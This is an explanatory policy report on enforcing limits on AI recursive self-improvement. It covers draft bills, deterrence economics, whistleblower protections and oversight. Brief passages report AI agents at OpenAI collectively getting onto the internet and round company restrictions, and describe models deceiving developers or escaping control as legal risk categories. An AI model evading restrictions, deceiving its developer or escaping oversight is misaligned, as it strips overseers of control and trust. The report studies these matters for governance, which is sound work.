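# Enforcing limits on AI self-improvement through whistleblowing, incident reporting, liability and scientific norms

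## What would a limit on AI self-improvement forbid, and why is it hard to check?

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems design or train more capable successors, which then do the same, with little or no human input. In the classic account, from 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good reasoned that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task would also surpass them at designing machines, so each generation could build a better one in an "intelligence explosion". The idea stayed hypothetical for decades, but by 2026 lawmakers were drafting bills about it because AI systems had begun to help build their successors.

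To build a new AI model, researchers and engineers ordinarily choose a design, prepare the data, write the training code and run many small experiments to learn which changes help. Then they start a large training run, which gradually adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers, called parameters or weights, to values that work well. In automated AI research, AI systems do some or all of this work. Even heavy automation need not amount to recursive self-improvement. A company could hand most of its experiments over to AI systems and still have people choose the aims, read the results and decide whether to build the next model.

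Those who want a limit mostly fear a loss of control. California warned of "a loss of human visibility into and control of AI technology development" in the Governor's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Some advocates of a limit want a red line, which nobody may cross whatever the benefit, while others want something closer to a speed limit. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, define "pacing the frontier" as moderating when AIs above a specified level of capability are created in a given jurisdiction. Campaigners often speak of the two together, but they require different evidence. For a red line, an inspector would have to show that something forbidden happened, and for a speed limit, that something permitted happened too fast.

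### From a scientists' statement to draft law

The Asilomar AI Principles, which a conference of researchers adopted in 2017, called for strict safety and control measures on self-improving systems, but not a ban. Scientists proposed a ban in March 2024 at a Beijing meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western researchers. The signatories, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, listed five red lines. One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". The rule also covers creating new systems of similar or greater ability. Because it applies to what a system is able to do, a developer could break it before any system had improved itself. It requires human assistance as well as approval, so a manager's signature on an otherwise automatic process would not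 be enough.

In September 2025, during the United Nations General Assembly, the Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. More than 200 prominent people and more than 70 organisations backed it. The call did not specify what to prohibit, but its organisers gave examples, including systems that replicate or significantly improve themselves without human authorisation. By early December 2026, governments had reached no such agreement.

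Pressure for limits grew during 2026, some of it from inside the industry. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed a July letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". In September, several heads of state issued a joint statement on control of frontier models. Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies*, replied for the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, that companies should immediately limit their use of recursive self-improvement. The next day, Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, relayed a CNBC report that Representative Ro Khanna planned a bill, with criminal penalties, to ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist.

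The most detailed federal text is the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. Its three sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, published an outline on 19 November 2026 and, according to Targeted News Service, a discussion draft on 2 December. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call it the first bill to deal directly with recursive self-improvement. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the US Commerce Department, require developers to set and keep to limits on how fast their models improve or on the resources used to build them. CAISI could also make developers "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think these powers together would allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research. The draft also includes a liability clause. The Commerce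 Secretary would gain emergency power to halt a model almost at once, but most other measures would start only after 18 months.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act includes self-improvement among its categories of risk. Hashim and colleagues judge it the least prescriptive of the three main federal bills, with no binding federal safety standards, though it too would let the government block dangerous models. The remaining bill, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. Checking models only at release would catch self-improvement late, because a company can use an unreleased model internally to build the next one. The SAFE draft addresses this by also having government evaluators test models before internal deployment.

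On 18 November the Governor of California published recommendations that included a power to cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement. The Keeping Human Control of AI Act, introduced on 7 December, would limit the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving laboratories may devote to recursive self-improvement, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). The state's emergency services office would adjust the caps every quarter, and independent verifiers would check monthly safety reports. In KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026), the legislators describe the package they introduced that day as establishing a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. A moratorium would stop the activity, whereas a cap would permit it up to a ceiling, so much will depend on which of the two the legislature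 passes.

None of these limits binds anyone today. The Beijing statement and the Global Call have no legal force. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft, and the revised FRONTIER Act is a bill. The original FRONTIER Act went to committee in the House of Representatives in July and was still pending there, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). California's cap exists as a recommendation and a newly introduced bill.

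The largest companies are bound by a weaker kind of law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus, in US states and abroad, on making developers adopt and publish safety frameworks, which are documents setting out how a company will handle severe risks. The leading example is California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements it will matter well beyond the state. The law applies to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, and sets the threshold at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations for training a model. Its heaviest duties fall on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. SB 53 does not forbid self-improvement, but it requires a large developer to follow its own published framework, so a company that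 included a limit in its framework would be legally bound by it until it rewrote the framework.

### Where the line would fall

The use of AI in AI development ranges continuously from a programmer accepting a suggested line of code to a model training its successor alone. The stages below simplify this range, and different teams at a single company can be at different stages at the same time.

| Stage | What the AI does | What people still do |
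|---|---|---|
| Assisted coding | Writes or corrects pieces of code on request | Design the experiments, review the code, make every research decision |
| Delegated experiments | Writes the code, runs a whole experiment and reports the result | Choose the questions and judge the answers |
| Automated research | Chooses questions, runs experiments and proposes the design of the next model | Set broad goals and approve large training runs |
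| Unaided succession | Designs, trains and tests its successor, which then repeats the process | Nothing that the process depends on |

Hardly anyone proposes to forbid assisted coding, and nearly every proposal would forbid unaided succession, so the disagreement is about the stages in between. California's recommendation defines recursive self-improvement as a model being able to design its own successor without human input, which is the bottom row of the table. A company could stay out of that row by having one employee press a button. The Beijing wording requires human assistance, so it is harder to satisfy this way, and it would also cover third-stage work that people approve but no longer contribute to. The SAFE draft sets no fixed line. CAISI would set one by specifying how much oversight counts as "meaningful", and could place it anywhere in the table.

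Other proposals limit computing power or impose a waiting period. The California bill would cap the share of computing power used for self-improvement, however automated the work is. A cap on the share is a loose limit when the total is growing. A laboratory that doubles its stock of chips may double its self-improvement work under the same percentage, unless the state lowers the cap at the next quarterly review. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed principles for legislation that include a waiting period. According to Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model may help to improve the next, and Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a wait of 14 days. The voluntary rule suggests that Anthropic already uses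 its new models to help develop their successors. A waiting period leaves the activity legal and is easier to state than a degree of autonomy, but someone still has to establish the day on which a model began to help.

The word "successor" is also hard to define. A model might find a more efficient training method that a human engineer uses in the next run, write practice problems from which a later model learns, or adjust its own weights slightly for a narrow task. In each case an AI system is used to improve another or itself, but none looks much like an intelligence explosion. A strict definition would cover a good deal of ordinary engineering, while a lax one would let a developer split a forbidden process into permitted steps. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on OpenAI's proposals for federal law, pointed out in June that metrics for recursive self-improvement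 did not yet exist. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a bill before Congress, starts from this lack of metrics and would have the government track AI self-improvement. The Office of Rep. Whitesides presents it as a response to the employees' letter. Representative Pat Harrigan, who co-leads the bill, wants to understand the technology before it "outruns our ability to measure it".

### What an inspector could see

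Technical verification means inspecting chips, data centres, code or models to give others confidence that no violation is taking place. It is best suited to large training runs. A leading AI chip of the early 2020s performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so a run at SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations would occupy about 29,000 such chips for 100 days and draw something like 40 megawatts, as much as a small town. A project on this scale leaves purchase records, electricity bills and buildings that a satellite can photograph. Inspectors could count the chips, compare logs of chip activity with the developer's account of the training, and test how much AI research the finished model can do unaided. Much of the equipment for doing this without exposing trade secrets is still immature, and the think tank IFP recommends that the US government speed up its development.

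Algorithm research leaves much less evidence. An experiment of 10²¹ operations, a hundred thousand times smaller than the run above, takes a single server with eight of the same chips less than four days. Its product may be a few lines of code, or an idea that fits in an email. A large laboratory runs a great many such experiments, which together use a lot of computing power, but they run on the same machines that serve customers and train ordinary products. An even greater difficulty is that the rule depends on whether a person or a model designed the experiment, and the load on the chips is the same either way. An inspector would need the laboratory's internal records, such as the instructions people gave to the AI agents and the messages in which someone did or did not make a decision, and would have to trust that the records were complete, whereas the laboratory's employees already know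 who designed the experiments.

### Evidence of a violation and assurance of compliance

For that reason some authors count whistleblowers as a layer of verification, alongside satellites and chip logs. An insider can reveal what those instruments miss, but the label blurs an important difference between detecting a violation and confirming compliance. The absence of a tip doesn't show that there is no violation, because employees may be loyal, frightened or unaware of what the team next door is doing.

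To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose an authority thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a company is breaking the rule. Insiders would report 30 per cent of real violations, and 1 per cent of innocent companies attract a false report. A report would raise the probability of a violation to about 88 per cent, but the absence of one would lower it only to 15 per cent. A clean result from an inspection regime that caught 95 per cent of violations, with the same rate of false alarms, would lower the probability to about 1 per cent.

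Whether the weaker kind of knowledge is enough depends on its use. A prosecutor needs evidence of a violation, and the chance that an employee will supply it may deter a company from cheating. Two rivals who agree to slow down together need more, because each will give up an advantage only while it believes the other is doing the same. Silence from the other's staff is weak evidence of that. "Verification" is therefore the better word for methods that can give rivals this assurance, and "enforcement" for the broader work of finding violations and imposing consequences.

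### Four mechanisms and three kinds of actor

Four means of enforcement can work without technical inspection. In a protected disclosure, a person reports wrongdoing or danger and the law forbids retaliation against them. An incident report, which the company usually must send, notifies an authority that a defined dangerous event or near miss has occurred. Legal liability makes a developer pay for harm if it was careless or, under strict liability, even if it was not. The research community's norms work through reputation and affect what colleagues will publish, fund, join or refuse to work on. Liability generally applies only after harm has occurred, while the other three can in principle address the conduct itself earlier.

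These enforcement tools reach some actors more easily than others. A frontier developer has thousands of employees who might blow the whistle, a regulator that knows where to find it, and assets that a court can seize. The late-2026 bills were written with such companies in mind.

Academics and hobbyists are a different case, particularly when they use open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Once a developer publishes the weights, it cannot withdraw them. Someone who has such a model improve itself on rented chips may have no employer, no colleagues who know of the project and little money to lose. A California cap that covered only five laboratories would not apply to them.

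Finally, a foreign government can run its own programme or shelter a company that runs one. It can classify the work, punish the insider who reports it and refuse to appear in another country's courts. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has drafted a treaty for states, but no American or Californian bill can place a duty on foreign governments.

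## How can a rule deter when nobody inspects for compliance?

A rule can deter people nobody is watching if they expect that a violation may be discovered later and leave them worse off than if they had complied. The economist Gary Becker published the standard model of this in 1968. His *Crime and Punishment* (1974), a reprint of the article, assumes that a person commits an offence when they expect to benefit more from it than from using the same time and resources elsewhere. On this view, offenders have the same basic motives as other people but differ in what they stand to gain or lose.

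For someone who weighs only average gains and losses, a penalty deters when

*p* × min(*F*, *W*) > *G*

Here *p* is the chance of being caught and punished, *F* is the penalty, *W* is the most the violator can lose, and *G* is the gain from breaking the rule rather than keeping it. The formula uses min(*F*, *W*), the smaller of the two, because someone who owns $50,000 can lose only $50,000 to a $1 million fine. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, set the ideal fine at the harm divided by the chance of detection. A violation that does $1 billion of harm and is detected one time in twenty would call for a fine of $20 billion.

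Wrongly fining compliant companies weakens deterrence as much as wrongly clearing violators, because a company that risks a fine even when it complies has less reason to comply. Suppose violators and compliant companies are equally likely to end up in court, and the court wrongly clears 25 per cent of the violators and wrongly fines 15 per cent of the compliant companies. By Polinsky and Shavell's formula, only 60 per cent of the deterrent effect remains. A limit that depends on whether human oversight was "meaningful" makes both errors more likely.

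### Three violators

The table applies the formula to a frontier developer, a university group and a hobbyist. Every figure is illustrative except the $1.4 trillion, which *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) gives as the valuation Anthropic sought for its stock-market listing in November.

| Violator | Gain | Chance of being caught and punished | Penalty | Most it can lose | Expected penalty |
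|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | $20 billion | 15% | $1 billion | $1.4 trillion | $150 million |
| University group | $300,000 | 90% | $10,000 | $500,000 | $9,000 |
| Hobbyist | $2,000 | 0.1% | $1 million | $50,000 | $50 |

The developer's 15 per cent chance of a penalty assumes that insiders report 30 per cent of violations, as in the earlier invented example, and that half of those reports lead to a penalty. The company has plenty to lose, but the fine is far too small compared with the gain. To deter the company, the fine would have to exceed $133 billion, a little under a tenth of the company's value.

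The university group wants a publication, and the paper would reveal what the group had done, so detection is almost certain. But under a rule written for large companies, the group would face little more than a reprimand, counted as $10,000 in the table. If a funder could withdraw a $500,000 grant, the expected penalty would rise to $450,000, more than enough to deter the group. The group could avoid detection by keeping the work secret, but it would then lose the publication.

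The chance of detection is too low to deter the hobbyist. Even someone who could pay the full $1 million would face an expected loss of only $1,000, half the gain. Since this hobbyist can lose no more than $50,000, the chance of punishment would have to rise fortyfold, to 4 per cent, for the expected loss to match the gain.

Prison can deter people who couldn't pay a large enough fine. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development. It would punish individuals with up to 20 years in prison and companies with a "corporate death penalty", according to Sanders's Senate office in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. If the hobbyist dreads 20 years in prison as much as losing $5 million, the expected penalty rises to $5,000 and the violation is no longer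 worthwhile. A 15 per cent chance of losing the whole company would cost the developer $210 billion on average, although a government that relied on the company might hesitate to dissolve it. Becker pointed out that if only the product of probability and penalty mattered, a state could save money by catching very few offenders and punishing them very harshly.

### Certainty and severity

Criminologists have found little support for that bargain. Nagin's *Deterrence* reviews the research and concludes that the certainty of being caught deters more effectively than the severity of the punishment. Longer federal sentences for gun crime in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent deterrent effect. In Florida, offending barely changed at 18, when young people come under the harsher adult courts. California's "three strikes" law, which threatens repeat offenders with 25 years or more, did reduce arrests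 among people with two strikes by about 20 per cent, but probably at a cost well above the benefit. By contrast, a randomised trial found that an imminent threat of even a short time in jail was a powerful incentive to pay overdue fines, so a penalty has to be unpleasant but need not be extreme.

Becker knew that judges put more faith in the certainty of punishment than in its severity, and explained this by supposing that offenders like risk. Nagin suggests another reason, that an arrest by itself can bring disapproval from friends and family and a loss of social and economic standing, whatever the court later decides.

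Most of this evidence concerns street crime and visible policing, so it applies only partly to AI laboratories. Nagin thinks that police deter mainly as sentinels, whose presence discourages crimes beforehand, and finds limited evidence that catching offenders afterwards deters others. After German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in 1944, robberies rose sharply but fraud was less affected. Secret self-improvement is more like fraud, since a patrol would not see it. The closest thing to a sentinel in a laboratory is a colleague who might report a violation, because the colleague may be present when someone decides to break the rule. An official who reads the report months later is responding after the fact, as a detective does.

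Studies of companies are weaker and less encouraging. *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) gathered 265 studies and found that law modestly deterred companies, but only in studies that compared companies or places at a single time. Punitive sanctions tended to deter, but few of their effects were statistically significant. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey et al., 2016) pooled 58 studies. Among measures used alone, only regulatory policy, a category that includes inspections, significantly deterred companies, and even that result was inconsistent. Combinations of measures deterred more reliably.

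That last finding favours using several of the four mechanisms together. But *In Search of Donald Campbell*, a policy essay on the meta-analysis, singles out more frequent inspections as particularly important, and a limit without technical verification would lack them. Khanna's planned bill, as Stan describes it, would fill part of this gap by placing independent auditors inside every frontier laboratory and having them report directly to a new federal agency.

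### Penalties that arrive after the system exists

A review of deterrence research from the consultancy NSI (2025) ranks the speed of punishment second in importance, behind its likelihood and ahead of its severity. Nagin is more cautious because researchers have studied speed far less than likelihood or severity, and its effect is ambiguous even in theory. Delay causes a further problem with self-improving AI because the more capable system may exist before anyone can act. The illustrative timeline below assumes that each generation of models takes 90 days to build the next.

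| Day | Enforcement | Development |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nobody outside the company knows | A model begins designing and training its successor without the required oversight |
| 30 | An employee finds out and seeks legal advice | The work continues |
| 90 | The employee reports to the authority | The first successor is ready and starts on the next |
| 180 | The authority obtains records and opens a case | The second successor is ready |
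| 270 | The authority orders a halt | The third successor is ready |
| 900 | The courts uphold a fine | Without the halt, the tenth successor would be ready |

A real case suggests the early delays are plausible. In July 2026 the public learned that more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI had found a way onto the internet and worked together to get round the company's restrictions. According to Sanders's office, OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover this, even though it was happening on the company's own systems.

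Outside judgement takes longer still. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined how the company had assessed its models as of 15 July. METR, an independent evaluator, agreed that the catastrophic risks were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. It published this view on 5 November, 113 days after 15 July. Crossing the threshold would not have broken any law, and METR had Anthropic's cooperation and a large amount of private data. An authority investigating an unwilling company would probably take longer.

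Any fixed delay also does more harm when development is faster. In a companion study, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed. If the central figure is right, a 900-day court case now spans as much progress as almost five years did before. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, Tolkien's tree-creature, who takes a day to say hello to another tree.

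A penalty that comes late can still deter, because the developer's decision depends on what it expects at the time. A company that discounts future money at 15 per cent a year would value a fine due in 900 days at about 30 per cent less than one due today. A larger fine could make up for that difference, but no fine can restore the situation before the system existed.

It therefore matters whether the law punishes the dangerous act or the eventual harm. Polinsky and Shavell compare fining the owner of a substandard chemical tank with fining the owner only after the tank leaks. Fining the act allows a smaller penalty, which helps when violators have limited assets, but the expected harm may be hard to estimate. For self-improvement, punishing the act would mean penalising the unsupervised training run on day 0, whether or not its product ever hurts anyone.

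### Developers in a race

The formula also assumes that the developer will still care about the penalty when it arrives. Suppose the company in the table thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that its self-improving system will give it a lead so large that no government could make a fine matter. The expected penalty then halves, and the fine needed to deter the company doubles to $267 billion.

Competition from a rival raises the necessary fine again. If the company thinks that holding back gives a competitor an even chance of getting there first, and that coming second would cost it $100 billion, then breaking the rule is worth another $50 billion. The fine must now exceed $933 billion, two-thirds of everything the company could lose. If the company put its chance of a commanding lead at 70 per cent instead of 50, no fine it could pay would be enough.

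Some developers believe that more than money is at stake. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that not building AI deprives humanity of its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian powers, but also called it reckless to build too fast. An executive who believes strongly enough in the harm of not building could accept a fine to prevent something worse. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require international coordination.

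One experiment gives some support to the idea that rivals influence behaviour more than penalties do. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants played a racing game in which a safe move advanced them one step and an unsafe move one and a half. Unsafe moves also earned more immediately, but they increased the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying the race. Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 per cent did not significantly change how often people chose unsafe moves. Players were more likely to choose an unsafe move after their opponent had done so, and there were signs that falling behind had a similar effect.

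The researchers did not plan their analysis of rivals' moves in advance, and the effect of race position was statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis. A setback in a game is also a poor stand-in for prosecution. Still, if developers respond to each other in this way, evidence that competitors are complying may restrain a company more than a higher fine would.

### Costs that do not come from a court

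Investors, insurers, staff and customers can also punish a violation without waiting for a verdict. Simpson and colleagues note that reputational damage can be a powerful deterrent for public companies. Suppose that news of a violation would knock 5 per cent, or $70 billion, off the value of the $1.4 trillion developer. A credible report could trigger that loss without a conviction, so the relevant probability is 30 per cent rather than 15. The expected cost is $21 billion, just above the $20 billion gain. In this example, the expected fall in the share price deters a violation that a $1 billion fine would not, at least when no rival is close.

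For this to work, the news has to get out and investors have to regard it as bad. They might instead conclude that the company has pulled ahead. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes the industry as an outright race for market share and investors' cash, which suggests that a successful violation could raise the share price. A small piece of evidence on the other side is that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the day it announced its 14-day waiting period and a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model, according to Parekh. Investors evidently did not punish restraint that morning, but we can infer little from one morning about how they would treat a violation.

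Insurance would deter developers only if insurers could estimate the risk and developers needed the cover. Khanna's plan to require liability insurance before a model's release would create that need. Customers could apply pressure only if a company that had kept to the limit offered a comparable product. None of these pressures would have much effect on a hobbyist, who has no shares, insurer or customers.

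Staff can penalize a developer sooner than anyone else can. A developer that expects a decisive lead can ignore a fine due in three years more easily than the resignation of engineers it needs to finish the system. Staff have this leverage only if enough of them know what the work is for and are willing to refuse it, and it will shrink as AI systems take over more of the research.

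## What protection does an insider have who reports a violation?

An employee considering whether to report a violation has to weigh how the company could retaliate. In May 2024 the public learned that OpenAI was pressing departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, even using public facts, or lose their vested equity, the shares and similar rights they had already earned. According to Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, OpenAI quickly apologised and promised not to enforce the terms. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at the company, had refused to sign, putting nearly $2 million at risk. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, write that OpenAI backed down in response to media coverage, while the law offered Kokotajlo little protection.

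In June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to give up non-disparagement agreements, set up an anonymous way to raise concerns, tolerate open criticism, and not punish people who go public after other channels have failed. They wrote that "ordinary whistleblower protections are insufficient because they focus on illegal activity," and that many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

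None of the proposed limits on AI self-improvement is yet law, so an engineer who reports that a company has let a model build its successor may be describing something dangerous but legal. Under a whistleblower law that protects only reports of lawbreaking, the engineer has to identify a law that the company broke. If the statute also protects reports of serious danger, the question becomes how serious and how definite the danger must be.

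### California's two protections

California has separate protections for reports of danger and reports of lawbreaking, and they cover different people. SB 53 protects reports of danger, but only by employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of a "critical safety incident". Under the California Legislature's *Labor Code section 1107*, most such incidents involve actual harm, such as a loss of control that causes death or injury. The exception is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, outside a test, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A safety researcher who tests models for such behaviour is clearly covered, but an engineer who runs the training and notices the same behaviour may not be.

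The covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. SB 53 limits that term to events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage, and that happen in one of a few listed ways. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, lists these as help with weapons of mass destruction, autonomous cyberattacks, serious crimes by an AI acting alone, and a model's escape from its developer's or user's control. The employee may report to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague who has the power to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who reported. Frontier developers may not make contracts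 that prevent covered employees from reporting in these ways, so exit terms like OpenAI's could no longer lawfully stop them.

The second protection, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, is older and covers all employees in California. It forbids retaliation against anyone who has reasonable cause to believe they are reporting a breach of state or federal law. SB 53 made this protection more useful by legally requiring large developers to follow their published safety frameworks. As a result, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, any employee who reports that their company has not followed its framework is protected, whatever their job.

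An employee who suffers retaliation under SB 53 can ask a court for a temporary order against the company and recover legal fees if they win. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the company's action, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. But Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises the law for lacking a proper time limit for claims and proper remedies.

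Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that legislators removed protections for contractors, board members and corporate officers that were in early drafts. A California Legislature analysis of the late amendments lists "Removal of contractors from whistleblower protections" alongside a cut in the maximum fine for developers from $10 million to $1 million. Contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry, so removing them leaves out a large part of the workforce. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, find the protections inadequate as written but think the state could make them adequate by interpreting them generously. For instance, the state might decide that an engineer with the power to pause a training run is "addressing" its risks and is therefore protected.

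### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's general whistleblower law protects people who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if no law has been broken, and it sets no minimum number of deaths. It also covers many individual contractors. Whistleblowers must normally try to tell their employer before going to a public body. Illinois has used a similar danger standard since January 2025, in a law that covers employees but not genuinely independent contractors. Both laws are of limited use because most employees of frontier developers work in California. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will also impose some AI-specific duties on developers, and staff in the state will be able to report breaches of them.

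In August 2026, the European Union extended its Whistleblower Directive to breaches of the AI Act. The Directive covers employees, contractors, trainees, volunteers and job applicants if they learned of the breach through work and had reasonable grounds to believe their information was true. A "breach" can be conduct that defeats the purpose of EU rules without strictly violating them, which helps someone who reports a new kind of danger. The authority that receives a report must acknowledge it within seven days and give feedback within three months. The European AI Office, which supervises the most capable models, accepts these reports through an online tool.

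As Kodama and Chen explain, people get enforceable rights under the Directive only if EU law governs their contracts. An engineer in San Francisco could use the AI Office's tool but could not go to a European court after losing the job. The EU's Code of Practice is broader in one respect. Its signatories, which include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, promise not to retaliate against "any person" who gives the authorities information about systemic risks, which include loss of control. The promise applies even if no law was broken and the person is not an employee, but it is a commitment to a regulator and gives the whistleblower no obvious right to sue.

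Two US federal laws might also protect insiders. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report fraud on shareholders, as Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* notes. If a listed developer told investors that people reviewed every training run when nobody did, an employee who reported this might be covered. A 2013 law protects employees of federal contractors who report, among other things, a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Several frontier developers sell to the government, but a court might hold that the law does not cover reports about a training run that no federal contract paid for.

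### Bills in Congress

The strongest federal proposal is the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which Republican Senator Chuck Grassley introduced with two other Republicans and three Democrats. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report any AI-related violation of federal law, a security lapse that could let someone steal an advanced system, or a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger". They could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, a member of Congress or a manager. A company that retaliated would have to reinstate them, pay twice their lost wages with interest and cover their legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or force a dispute into private arbitration.

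The Senate sent the bill to a committee on 15 May 2025, the day it was introduced, and BillTrack50 lists no action since. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed almost identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. By early December neither version had become law. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any unfinished bill would then have to be reintroduced.

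The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published in June 2026, has a much narrower whistleblower section. Bullock points out in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that it protects only reports of federal lawbreaking, and that California and other states already protect those reports. The draft would also suspend, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate AI development. Section 1102.5 would probably survive because it is a general employment law, but the draft could suspend the SB 53 duties that employees can now report companies for breaching. Trahan's office told Bullock it might be willing to add protection for reports of danger.

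Obernolte and Trahan instead dropped the whistleblower section when they turned the core of the draft into the FRONTIER Act in July. Under the version they introduced, members of the public and employees could send the government confidential incident reports, but an employer could still dismiss an employee for doing so. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, reported in August that a cosponsor wanted a committee vote in September and new language on containing AI systems. The original bill was still in committee at the end of the year.

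Two broader bills could provide some of the same protection. Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026) describes a bill that she, Trahan and Tom Kean introduced in October to protect people who report wrongdoing at companies under the Federal Trade Commission's jurisdiction. The commission polices deceptive business claims, so the bill might protect someone who reports that a company's public promise of human oversight is false. A bipartisan bill on contractor whistleblowers reached the House floor on 30 November, but members postponed it after an objection that too few of them were present, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Two New Senators, a Permitting Rule, and a Whistleblower Bill* (2026).

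### One engineer under each law

The table shows whether each law would forbid a large developer from retaliating against an engineer who reports that a model is training its successor and that nobody reviews the work. It assumes that no harm has occurred and that the engineer works where the law applies.

| Law or bill | Employee tells an authority | Independent contractor tells an authority | Either one goes to the press |
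|---|---|---|---|
| California (in force) | Yes, if the company broke its published framework or another law; otherwise probably not | No | No |
| New York (in force) | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific | Usually the same as for an employee | No |
| Illinois (in force) | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific | No | No |
| EU Directive (in force) | Yes, with reasonable grounds to suspect a breach of the AI Act | Same as for an employee | Yes, if official channels have failed or the danger is urgent |
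| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Yes, if the engineer reasonably believes that the company is mishandling a substantial and specific danger | Same as for an employee | No |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | No, because no federal law forbids the conduct | No | No |
| FRONTIER Act (as introduced) | No | No | No |

In California, an insider's protection depends mainly on what the company has promised. SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to deal with risks from the internal use of its models, including the risk that a model evades oversight. If the company promised in its framework that a person would review every training run, the engineer is reporting a breach of the law, and section 1102.5 applies. If it promised only "appropriate" oversight, the engineer has to argue that automated checks were not enough.

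Without a breach to report, the engineer would need SB 53's protection for reporting dangers, which probably excludes anyone outside the risk team. Even a member of that team could struggle to qualify, because SB 53 treats a model's escape from its developer's control as a possible cause of catastrophe, but here the managers allowed the model to do the work. A company can therefore weaken its employees' protection by promising less in its framework.

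A binding limit would remove much of this difficulty. If California enacted its proposed cap on self-improvement, exceeding the cap would break state law, and section 1102.5 would protect any employee who reported it on reasonable grounds. If Congress passed a federal limit, the Great American AI Act's narrow protection would likewise cover employees who reported violations. Danger-based protection matters most before a limit becomes law and, afterwards, for conduct the limit doesn't cover.

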